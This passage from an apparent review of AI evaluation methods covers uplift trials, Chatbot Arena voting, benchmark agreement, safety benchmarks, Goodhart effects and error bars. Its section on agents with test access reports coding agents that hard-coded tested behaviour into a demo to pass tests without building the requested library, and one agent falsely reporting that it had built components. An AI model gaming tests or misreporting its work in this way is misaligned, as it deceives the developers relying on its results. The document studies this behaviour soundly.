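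METR has since tried a design in which everybody has AI and nobody chooses the task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, reports a pilot in which participants spent eight hours making a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Each used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covers only one task and does not show how much either model helps compared with working without AI. But leaderboards also compare models with each other, so repeating this design with more models and tasks would produce a good criterion for judging leaderboards.

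Some estimates of AI's usefulness depend on benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Because the estimate depends on benchmarks, it cannot serve as independent evidence that high benchmark scores lead to useful work.

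### Review queues and later defects

A developer who writes code faster may only shift work to whoever reviews it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms. They compared how work changed at firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding productivity rose with both simpler assistants and agents, but the firms' software output rose less. With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. Because firms choose when to adopt AI, the study is weaker evidence of cause than a randomized trial, but it covers far more people and includes the work of colleagues.

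Suppose a code change used to take six hours to write and four to review. If an agent halves the writing time but the review now takes five hours, the total falls from ten hours to eight, so the firm saves only 20%. If reviewers were already the bottleneck, the firm may finish fewer changes than before.

Faults that appear after release would be a good check on both tests and reviewers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites figures from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than their output. Bugs per developer is a poor measure of quality, because someone who writes twice as much code of the same quality will produce twice as many bugs. Incidents per change is a better measure,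 but it rises if changes get larger. By the time a team knows how many faults a model introduced, newer models have usually replaced it.

### What users vote for

Voting sites collect another kind of criterion on a very large scale. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes cover whatever people choose to ask, so they reflect things that few benchmarks score, such as tone, clarity and whether the model understood a vague request. To turn votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which each AI model has a rating and only the difference between the ratings *a* and *b* matters:

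$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

If A wins 64% of its contests with B, it leads by about 0.58.

People also tend to prefer longer answers and neat formatting. A statistician can adjust for length by replacing *a* − *b* with *a* − *b* + *γℓ*, where *ℓ* is how much longer A's answers are and *γ* is how strongly voters favour length. If length accounts for 0.40 of A's lead of 0.58, the remaining 0.18 means that A would win only about 54% of contests between answers of equal length. When the site's operators adjusted for style in a similar way in 2024, length had a much larger effect than headings, lists or bold type. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

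Adjusting votes for answer length can remove credit for real quality as well as for padding, because a longer answer may cover a case that the shorter one missed. Researchers could separate the two effects by padding some answers without adding information and checking how many more votes they win.

Voters also judge only what they can see. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer may not notice that a confident reply is wrong, and someone who votes after reading code for a minute can't know whether it will still be easy to change a year later. Even after finishing their tasks, the developers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI on their own work by 39 percentage points. Leaving aside the private testing of model variants on these sites, votes are good evidence of what people like. They are better evidence of usefulness for a birthday poem, where the user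 mostly needs to like the result, than for a change to a bank's payment software.

### Writing the criterion into the test

Another approach is to build the standards of real users into the grader. For FrontierCode, more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks from 36 projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They turned their standards into a list of criteria. Some criteria are *blockers*, which a change must meet for the maintainers to accept it, and the rest cover lesser matters such as readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets, so an acceptable but untidy change might get 0.7.

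Lu and colleagues describe several checks that ordinary tests lack. The grader runs the system's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they must fail, and checks that the change leaves unrelated files alone. For some tasks, a model adapts the tests to the submitted code so that a good change doesn't fail just because it uses a different function name. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run in that version also scores zero if the evaluators flag it for looking up a solution online.

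At the launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These figures imply scores of roughly 87% on the easiest 50 and 55% on the middle 50, if the same reasoning setting produced all three reported scores. The maintainers chose tasks meant to be hard, so none of the percentages is an estimate of how often a maintainer would accept the model's work on an ordinary day.

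FrontierCode covers more of what maintainers care about than SWE-bench does, but Lu and colleagues report no comparison between its scores and maintainers' actual decisions to merge. Their claim of greater accuracy is also unclear, because they give the same figure, 81%, once as a reduction in false acceptances compared with SWE-Bench Pro and once as a reduction in all grading errors compared with other leading benchmarks. Cognition, which developed FrontierCode, sells a coding agent, Devin, and keeps the tasks private, so outsiders cannot easily check its claims. A study like METR's would settle much of this. Maintainers who had not written the criteria could review a mix of passing and failing changes without knowing the scores. If they accepted passing and failing changes equally often, the criteria would reflect little more than the preferences of the people who wrote them.

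*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the work by the standards Epoch AI expects of people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of benchmark results, and none met its standard for an employee. The index can still rank models correctly, since even the best available model may not be good enough for the job. However, one research group's tasks are a narrow sample and provide little evidence about programming elsewhere.

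### When an agent can run the tests

Adding criteria to a grader does not guarantee that a system will deliver what the criteria leave out. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table. The original used React, a framework for web interfaces, and the new version had to use another framework, Angular. The instructions specified a reusable library, meaning code that other programmers could put into their own applications. The researchers graded the result with 222 automated tests that clicked through a small demo application, which was supposed to use the library.

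Each agent ran three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. In one condition the agents never saw the tests. In the other two they could run the tests and see which ones failed, but could not read the test code. Ma and colleagues then inspected four parts of each library, such as sorting and column resizing, to see whether the demo used them.

| Condition | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with an unused or missing part |
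|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 148–189 | 0 of 6 |
| Access, with a warning that the tests were not the goal | 161–222 | 2 of 6 |
| Access, without the warning and some other guidance | 221–222 | 5 of 6 |

Without access to the tests, the agents wrote real but unfinished libraries. In 11 of the 12 runs with access, the agent ran the tests and passed at least 221 of them. But in seven of those 11 runs, the agent had written some of the tested behaviour directly into the demo, where other programmers could not reuse it. In the remaining run, the agent scored 161 because it never used the tests.

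To check whether the demos depended on the libraries, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries and ran the tests again. One Claude run and one GPT run had each passed all 222 tests, including 29 on resizing. With the library's resizing code disabled, Claude's run failed 12 of the 29, as it should if the demo depended on the library. GPT's run still passed all 29. In another run, the GPT agent reported that it had built the table's components, but it had delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

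The tests accurately measured the behaviour they checked, and a correct library would have passed all of them, but passing them did not show that the library existed. The grading was partly at fault, because the agents supplied the demo as well as the library. For the runs without access, Ma and colleagues wrote their own small applications around each library. Doing this for every run would have exposed the missing parts, but it would have taken more work because each agent designed its library differently.

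This evidence comes from one task and two agents, so it does not show how common the problem is. Most coding benchmarks also hide their tests, as in the condition where every library was real. But many developers now tell an agent to keep working until a set of tests passes. A near-perfect result is then weaker evidence that the agent delivered what they asked for, and they need to check separately anything the tests do not cover.

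## Whether agreement between benchmarks shows a common ability

Checking scores against real work is slow, and most models never go through it. Defenders of benchmarks have a quicker argument. They can grant that every test has faults and still point out that different tests put models in much the same order. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, explains the hope behind this. Users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on one mathematics benchmark, and many flawed measurements together should give a better estimate than any one of them. In full, the argument has four premises:

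1. Different teams built the benchmarks, with different tasks and graders, so the faults in one have nothing to do with the faults in another.
2. The benchmarks still rank models in much the same order.
3. Unrelated faults cannot produce agreement, so something that the benchmarks share must produce it.
4. What they share is that all of them draw on one ability.

If all four are true, a combined score measures that ability better than any single benchmark does.

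### Why unrelated errors cancel

Psychologists express this idea as a one-factor model:

$$\text{score} = \text{loading} \times \text{ability} + \text{error}$$

Score and ability are both measured in standard deviations above or below the average model. The loading is the correlation between the benchmark and the ability, and the error covers everything specific to that benchmark, including luck. If a model's ability is 1 standard deviation above average and a benchmark has a loading of 0.9, the model's expected score is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the grader rejects several of its correct answers, the error might be −0.3, which would lower the score to 0.6.

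When the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. Under the same assumption, an average of several benchmarks can measure the ability much better than a single benchmark does. Ten benchmarks with loadings of 0.7 correlate only 0.49 with each other, but their average correlates 0.95 with the ability.

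### How much benchmarks agree

Benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI compared benchmarks by rank correlation, which considers only the order of the models, and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a mean correlation of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in July 2026. Every pair correlated positively, and a single weighted sum of the scores captured 79.4% of their variance. That analysis covers 96 configurations but fewer models, because some models appear at several reasoning settings.

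Epoch AI's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, relies on this agreement. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it now combines 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Each model *m* has a capability *C<sub>m</sub>*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D<sub>b</sub>* and a slope *α<sub>b</sub>*. The predicted score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m-D_b)}}$$

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50% and a model with a capability of 160 should score 73%. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A computer can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together, even though few models have scores on every benchmark.

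The index also corrects for some grading errors. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three lower tiers, so Epoch AI treats 57% as the maximum score and converts a raw score of 40% to 70%.

The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with its own benchmarks, which is unsurprising because they are its inputs. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) provides a better check by fitting a one-ability model to results from 30 agent benchmarks. Its ranking of 74 models correlated 0.84 with Epoch AI's, but the two rankings are not fully independent because they share at least eight benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and GDPval.

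### Faults that benchmarks share

The defence fails to the extent that the benchmarks share faults. Suppose each of the ten benchmarks still has a loading of 0.7 on the ability, but also a loading of 0.5 on an unrelated advantage, such as having memorized popular software projects.

| | Unrelated errors only | With a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two benchmarks | 0.49 | 0.74 |
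| Correlation between the ten-benchmark average and the ability | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The shared fault makes the benchmarks agree more with each other and makes their average a worse measure of the ability. Adding more benchmarks with the same fault hardly helps, because the average's correlation with the ability can never exceed 0.81.

SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro share a fault, because all three draw on public GitHub projects whose fixes are online. In Cursor's tests, access to the web and the project history raised Composer 2.5's scores on both Pro and Multilingual much more than it raised Claude Opus 4.6's. With that access, the two benchmarks therefore agreed in overstating Composer's ability relative to Claude's.

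The form of the questions can also produce agreement. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and adapted a method that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske published in 1959 for measuring several qualities in several ways. If a multiple-choice reasoning test agrees better with a multiple-choice test of something else than with an open-ended reasoning test, the format is producing some of the agreement. Desai and colleagues found that some benchmarks with similar designs correlated more strongly than benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing.

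### Size as a rival explanation

Even benchmarks that share no faults could agree because some models are much bigger than others. Kearns tested this using results from 4,395 open models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between scores on different sets was 0.64. After Kearns controlled for each model's number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, the average fell to 0.48.

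Kearns argues that both existing ways of extracting abilities from such scores mishandle model size. Factor models leave it out. When Kearns fitted one, a single factor explained 72% of the variance shared by the question sets, and model size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. Apparent general ability may therefore largely reflect model size.

Kearns also criticizes *observational scaling laws*, which predict a model's score on a new task from a few abilities estimated from its other scores. Ruan and colleagues, who introduced these laws, estimated the abilities with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that vary most across models. This method has no error term, so a benchmark's quirks, such as an awkward answer format, become part of the estimated ability.

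Kearns's combined model takes size from the scaling laws and the error term from the factor models. In simplified notation, it is

$$\text{ability} = w\,\log(\text{size}) + \text{remainder}$$

$$\text{transformed score} = \text{loading} \times \text{ability} + \text{error}$$

The transformation allows for lucky guesses and for the S-shaped curve that scores tend to follow as models grow. The remainder lets two models of the same size differ in ability. The fitted statistical model has three main factors, which explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. The first mostly reflects simple counting and parsing, and the third reflects multi-step tasks such as tracking shuffled objects.

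In Kearns's thesis, transforming the scores, rather than including size, seems to have broken up the dominant general factor. Without size, the transformed scores still produced almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns, however, concludes that including size exposes the dominant factor as an illusion.

To test how well abilities predict scores, Kearns left out one question set at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the omitted set to estimate how those abilities related to scores on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20% from that relationship.

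| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Combined model | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

The combined model beat the observational scaling law on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). That test treats the two lists of errors as independent. A paired test, which compares the errors set by set, suits the design better and gives a *p* of about 0.18, also not significant. About 70% of the total advantage comes from one set, where the task is to use a timetable of someone's day to work out when they could have gone somewhere.

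The experiment is good evidence that scores on other tasks predict a new score much better than model size does, but weak evidence that the combined model is the best way to use those scores. All the questions were multiple-choice, and none required a model to repair software. Many models on the leaderboard are also closely related. Ilić and Gignac studied an earlier version of the leaderboard and cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones, whereas Kearns dropped only those with missing results.

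### Progress on everything at once

Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The main factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, so most of the agreement remained, at least by this measure.

Adjusting for model size or release date can remove real improvement along with error, since larger and newer models may do better because they are more capable. But that improvement may be in several separate abilities. New cars, for example, are generally both safer and more economical than cars from 1990. Ranking cars from across those decades by safety would give an order similar to ranking them by fuel economy, even though engineers had to work on brakes and engines separately.

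Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the same distinction to models. In a "deep" world, performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on one underlying ability, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want and developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

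If benchmark scores agree because they reflect a common ability, a high general index is a good reason to expect a model to succeed at an unusual task. If they agree because developers train for many kinds of task, the index is weak evidence unless the developer happened to train for something similar. Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general trend, but outsiders do not know what is unusual for a model whose training data is secret.

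Agreement across a wide range of models is also weak evidence of agreement about the leading ones. Suppose two benchmarks rank 20 models identically, except that they put the top five in opposite orders. Their rank correlation is 0.97 across all 20 models but −1 among the top five, which are the ones a buyer is likely to consider. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to correlate more when the models they cover have a wide range of release dates. METR's estimates of how long a task models can complete, for instance, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the right order.

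### Safety or capability?

A benchmark may not measure the quality it is named for if its results agree just as well with tests of a different quality. BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model. Desai and colleagues found that the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy resembles rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore raise a model's BBQ score by improving its reasoning, without making it any fairer.

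Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, looked for this problem in four safety benchmarks for agents. In R-Judge, a model reads records of other agents' work and decides whether they are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. They ran the benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and compared the results with scores on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge.

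R-Judge's correlation with MMLU depends on how R-Judge is scored. Its headline score, F1, combines *precision*, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with *recall*, the share of unsafe records that the model flags. F1 correlated 0.76 with MMLU. But the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe, calculated from the same answers, correlated only 0.16.

F1 also rewards a system that makes no judgment at all. If a share *π* of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of *π*, so that

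$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

With 52.7% of the records unsafe, this program scores 0.690, more than five of the 21 real models.

AgentHarm has a different weakness, because an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, the best AgentHarm score went to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that got 30% on GPQA, where guessing gets 25%. Incompetence may have helped it, but can't be the only reason for its score, since the similarly weak Mistral-Nemo had one of the worst scores.

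The best evidence that AgentHarm measures something besides capability comes from a separate test of whether models could be tricked into answering forbidden requests. After controlling for MMLU and GPQA scores, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with safety on that test. This is convergent evidence for one kind of safety, unwillingness to comply with harmful requests, though the plausible range for the correlation is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97.

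Discriminant evidence is harder to obtain. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between the safety scores and success at ordinary customer-service tasks after controlling for academic knowledge. With about 20 models, however, they could reliably detect only correlations of roughly 0.62 or more, so they could have missed a moderate link. Small samples can also produce spurious links. R-Judge and AgentHarm scores appeared negatively correlated among the first seven models (−0.64), but the correlation among 18 models was 0.02.

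Safety benchmarks can be sound and still agree poorly, because they may test different skills. For example, a model may be able to spot danger in someone else's work but fail to refuse a harmful order, or the reverse. When agreement is low, a score on one of these benchmarks can't be used as a general measure of safety.

### Whether coding and reasoning need two names

The same question applies to "coding" and "reasoning". Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, which suggests some separation but not much. Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks often correlated as strongly across those labels as within them, but they excluded multi-turn tasks and so did not test coding agents.

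*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a much larger separation, with a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Some of its correlations come from as few as five models, and a correlation of 0.04 from five models would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.87 to 0.89. Its secondary pattern groups HumanEval with easy arithmetic problems, and harder mathematics with graduate-level science, so it does not separate code from mathematics either.

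Krsteski and colleagues built separate scales for programming and mathematics, which correlated 0.85 and 0.84 with Epoch AI's indices for the same subjects. This agreement supports each scale as a measure of its subject. Evidence that the two scales measure different things would also require the programming scale to correlate less with Epoch AI's mathematics index than with its programming index, but the paper plots only three comparisons, and this is not one of them.

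A category of benchmarks can be useful for prediction even if it doesn't measure a separate ability. Zhu tested this on four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work and include command-line tasks. These did not form a separate factor. But when Zhu predicted scores on each from the other 11 benchmarks, three factors did slightly better than one under the best-fitting methods. Three factors also did better for the eight academic benchmarks, so the extra information was not specifically economic. With prediction methods that use decision trees, one factor did better than three.

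The clearest sign that coding and mathematics differ comes from Claude models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have done better at software engineering than their general index predicts, and that Claude models have done worse at mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general index.

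A gap between two scores for a single model deserves more caution. If two tests have reliabilities *ρ*<sub>1</sub> and *ρ*<sub>2</sub> and correlate at *r*, and their scores are equally spread out, the reliability of the difference between them is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(\rho_1+\rho_2)-r}{1-r}$$

If two scores each have a reliability of 0.9 and their correlation is 0.8, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.5, so half the variation in the gap is noise. A gap that recurs over several model generations, as Claude's lead in software engineering has, is much less likely to be noise.

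Separate names for coding and mathematics are worth keeping when comparing models, because a buyer who needs code repaired could choose the wrong model by relying on a general index or a mathematics score. The names are weak evidence that the two abilities are separate. Epoch AI's separate indices also cannot show whether models are improving faster at code or at mathematics. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales both indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

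## Tuning to the test, selective reporting and saturation

A benchmark score that is a good guide to ability can become a poor one when developers begin to treat it as a goal. This is a case of Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary economics, that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern in the 1990s.

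### Choosing by score and changing to suit it

Benchmark scores can become misleading when people use them to choose systems or change systems to raise them. Choosing usually does less harm. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a coding model, runs each once on a benchmark and releases the one with the highest score. Each score reflects the version's real ability plus some error, and the error probably raised the highest score. If half the variance in the scores is error, a version that scores 6 points above the average is likely to be only 3 points better than average. The version with the highest score is still the best choice on the evidence, and anyone who knows how noisy the scores are can correct for the exaggeration.

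Now suppose the company reads the failed attempts and finds that many ran out of time. The benchmark allows 100 minutes per task, so the company sets the scaffold to submit whatever code exists after 95 minutes. Some unfinished repairs pass, and the score rises by 3 points in every run. Users who set no time limit don't benefit. Among earlier systems, higher scores went with better repairs, but this time the score rose without any improvement in the repairs. Because the increase appears in every run, adjusting for random variation between runs will not remove it.

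Tuning improves a system only if the developer changes a cause of quality, not just a sign of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, careful programmers may write more comments, but adding comments to a faulty program does not repair it.

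Simply picking the top scorer can also go wrong if there are enough candidates. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the candidates with the highest measures are still better than average. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme ability, higher measures can go with lower ability at the top. For example, one in a thousand versions of a model might learn to overwrite the tests and score 100%. A company that tries 20 versions will probably not get one, so its top scorer is likely to be good, but a company that tries 10,000 can expect about ten, and they will take the top places.

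### Practice that carries over

Training a model on coding tasks can improve its coding ability as well as its benchmark score. This is reasonable if developers keep the benchmark's own tasks out of the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check for this overlap that compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared text, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning.

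A check like this guards against training on leaked items, but a developer can fit a system to a benchmark without training on its tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated use of the same test as a separate way for information to leak. If a developer tries 200 wordings of the scaffold's instructions on one benchmark and keeps the best, the chosen wording will suit those tasks in particular.

The best evidence of real improvement is a gain on new tasks that need the same skill. *GDPevo* (2026) tests whether agents learn from experience, using five practice tasks and five test tasks in each of 24 business settings. It explains why these tasks must be chosen carefully. If the practice tasks demonstrate the exact procedure that the test requires, an agent may only be reusing a template. If they are unrelated to the test, a lack of improvement does not show that the agent cannot learn.

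In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effects of training on data from the voting site Chatbot Arena carry over to other benchmarks. They trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of the training data that came from the site, and compared them on two benchmarks. One was ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests from the site with answers judged by a model, and the other was MMLU, the test of academic knowledge.

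| Training data from the site | Wins on ArenaHard against Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to the site. The ArenaHard column is good evidence that such data helps on requests of the same kind. The MMLU column is much weaker evidence that the gains are limited to those requests, because training on conversations might make a model a better assistant without improving its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry. Open-ended requests from a different source would have been a fairer comparison. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena, which runs the site, also objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes.

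A live site does not fully prevent this kind of tuning, because users repeat requests. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests they received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

### The best of several variants

A developer can also raise a published score without improving anything, by testing several variants and reporting only the best. Suppose five variants each have a true score of 80%, and luck independently raises or lowers each measured score by 2 points with equal chance. The best of the five will score 82% unless all five are unlucky, in which case it will score 78%. That happens 1 time in 32, so the reported score averages about 81.9%.

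Real luck comes in more than two sizes. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* equally good variants is expected to score

$$\text{true score} + c_N\,\sigma$$

where *c<sub>N</sub>* is 0.56 for two variants and rises slowly with *N*. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) supplies a realistic *σ*. It reports 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two scaffolds, in which the standard deviation between repeated runs exceeded 1.5 points even at the setting meant to make models least random. With a *σ* of 1.5, the gains are:

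| Equally good variants tested | Expected gain from reporting the best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points |
| 50 | 3.4 points |

A reader who sees only the winning score cannot make the correction without knowing how many variants there were.

Choosing among benchmarks has the same effect. If two equally good models are tested on ten benchmarks, each will lead on about five by luck, and either developer could report only those five in a launch announcement. Internal benchmarks make the choice harder to check. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, which reported scores on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks, so outsiders cannot check whether the gain is real.

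Leaving out tasks can also change a score, even when the reason is innocent. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of problems with the test environments. If a model passes 334 of 477 tasks, its score is 70%. On all 500, its score could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it passes.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

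Singh and colleagues argued that the best-of-several effect was distorting Chatbot Arena's ranking. The site let developers enter unreleased models under false names, see the results privately and publish only the variant they preferred. From January to March 2025, the team collected contests from the site and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because models can misidentify their makers.

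The disagreement is mostly about how much testing multiple variants helped. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found large gains, but they report about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of contests. LMArena replied that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary. By its own analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, enough to win just under 52% of contests, and the advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

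Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit noise by picking the best of several results. Margins of about 21 points either way imply a standard error of nearly 11, so the best of ten identical copies would score about 16 points too high until more votes came in. Luck alone therefore gives an advantage closer to LMArena's figure than to 100 points.

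A larger gain requires variants that differ from one another, and the two sides disagree about what counts as a distortion. The Decoder quotes the operators as saying that if testing helps developers optimize for people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is a fair defence if the developer releases the winning variant and if votes reflect what users need. Singh and colleagues reply that a developer with many entries can outrank one that has better models on average but enters only one. LMArena says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may enter as many variants as the site can handle. Both sides have a stake, since LMArena runs the site and Cohere, which employs many of the paper's authors, enters its own models.

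The winning variant of Llama 4 was not the one Meta published. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and then added the published version. Even if the first score was accurate, it did not measure the published model.

The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began marking a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" in September 2025, until the model receives enough votes after release. In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena promises a public list of retired models. A developer who wants a score published before release must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

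Developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on the number of variants tested at a time, such as three. New votes remove the part of a score that came from luck, so the change addresses the statistical complaint fairly well. But the site still doesn't require developers to disclose how many variants they tried, and a developer with many variants can select for whatever voters like.

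### How large a gap has to be

Even a developer who reports a single honest run has a score that depends partly on chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool. Each result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the system passes 80% of the pool, a pass is 0.2 above the average and a failure is 0.8 below it, so the variance of one result is

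$$0.8\times 0.2^2 + 0.2\times 0.8^2 = 0.16$$

This equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the pass rate. Averaging *n* independent results divides the variance by *n*, and the square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true rate:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.16}{500}}\approx 0.018$$

For 500 tasks, the standard error is about 1.8 points. If two systems each have this standard error, the gap between their scores has a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. A gap is conventionally called significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, which here is 5 points, or 25 tasks. Two equally good systems would differ by that much only about one time in 20. On a benchmark with 66 tasks, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, the gap would have to be nearly 14 points to be significant. A smaller gap is slight evidence that the leader is better,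 but not enough to base a choice on.

The 5-point figure assumes that the two systems took separate samples of tasks. Usually they attempt the same ones, and then a task-by-task comparison is much more sensitive. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores, so that part of the luck cancels out of the difference. Only the tasks on which the systems disagree matter. If *b* tasks are solved only by system A and *c* only by system B, the standard error of the gap is

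$$\frac{\sqrt{(b+c)-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

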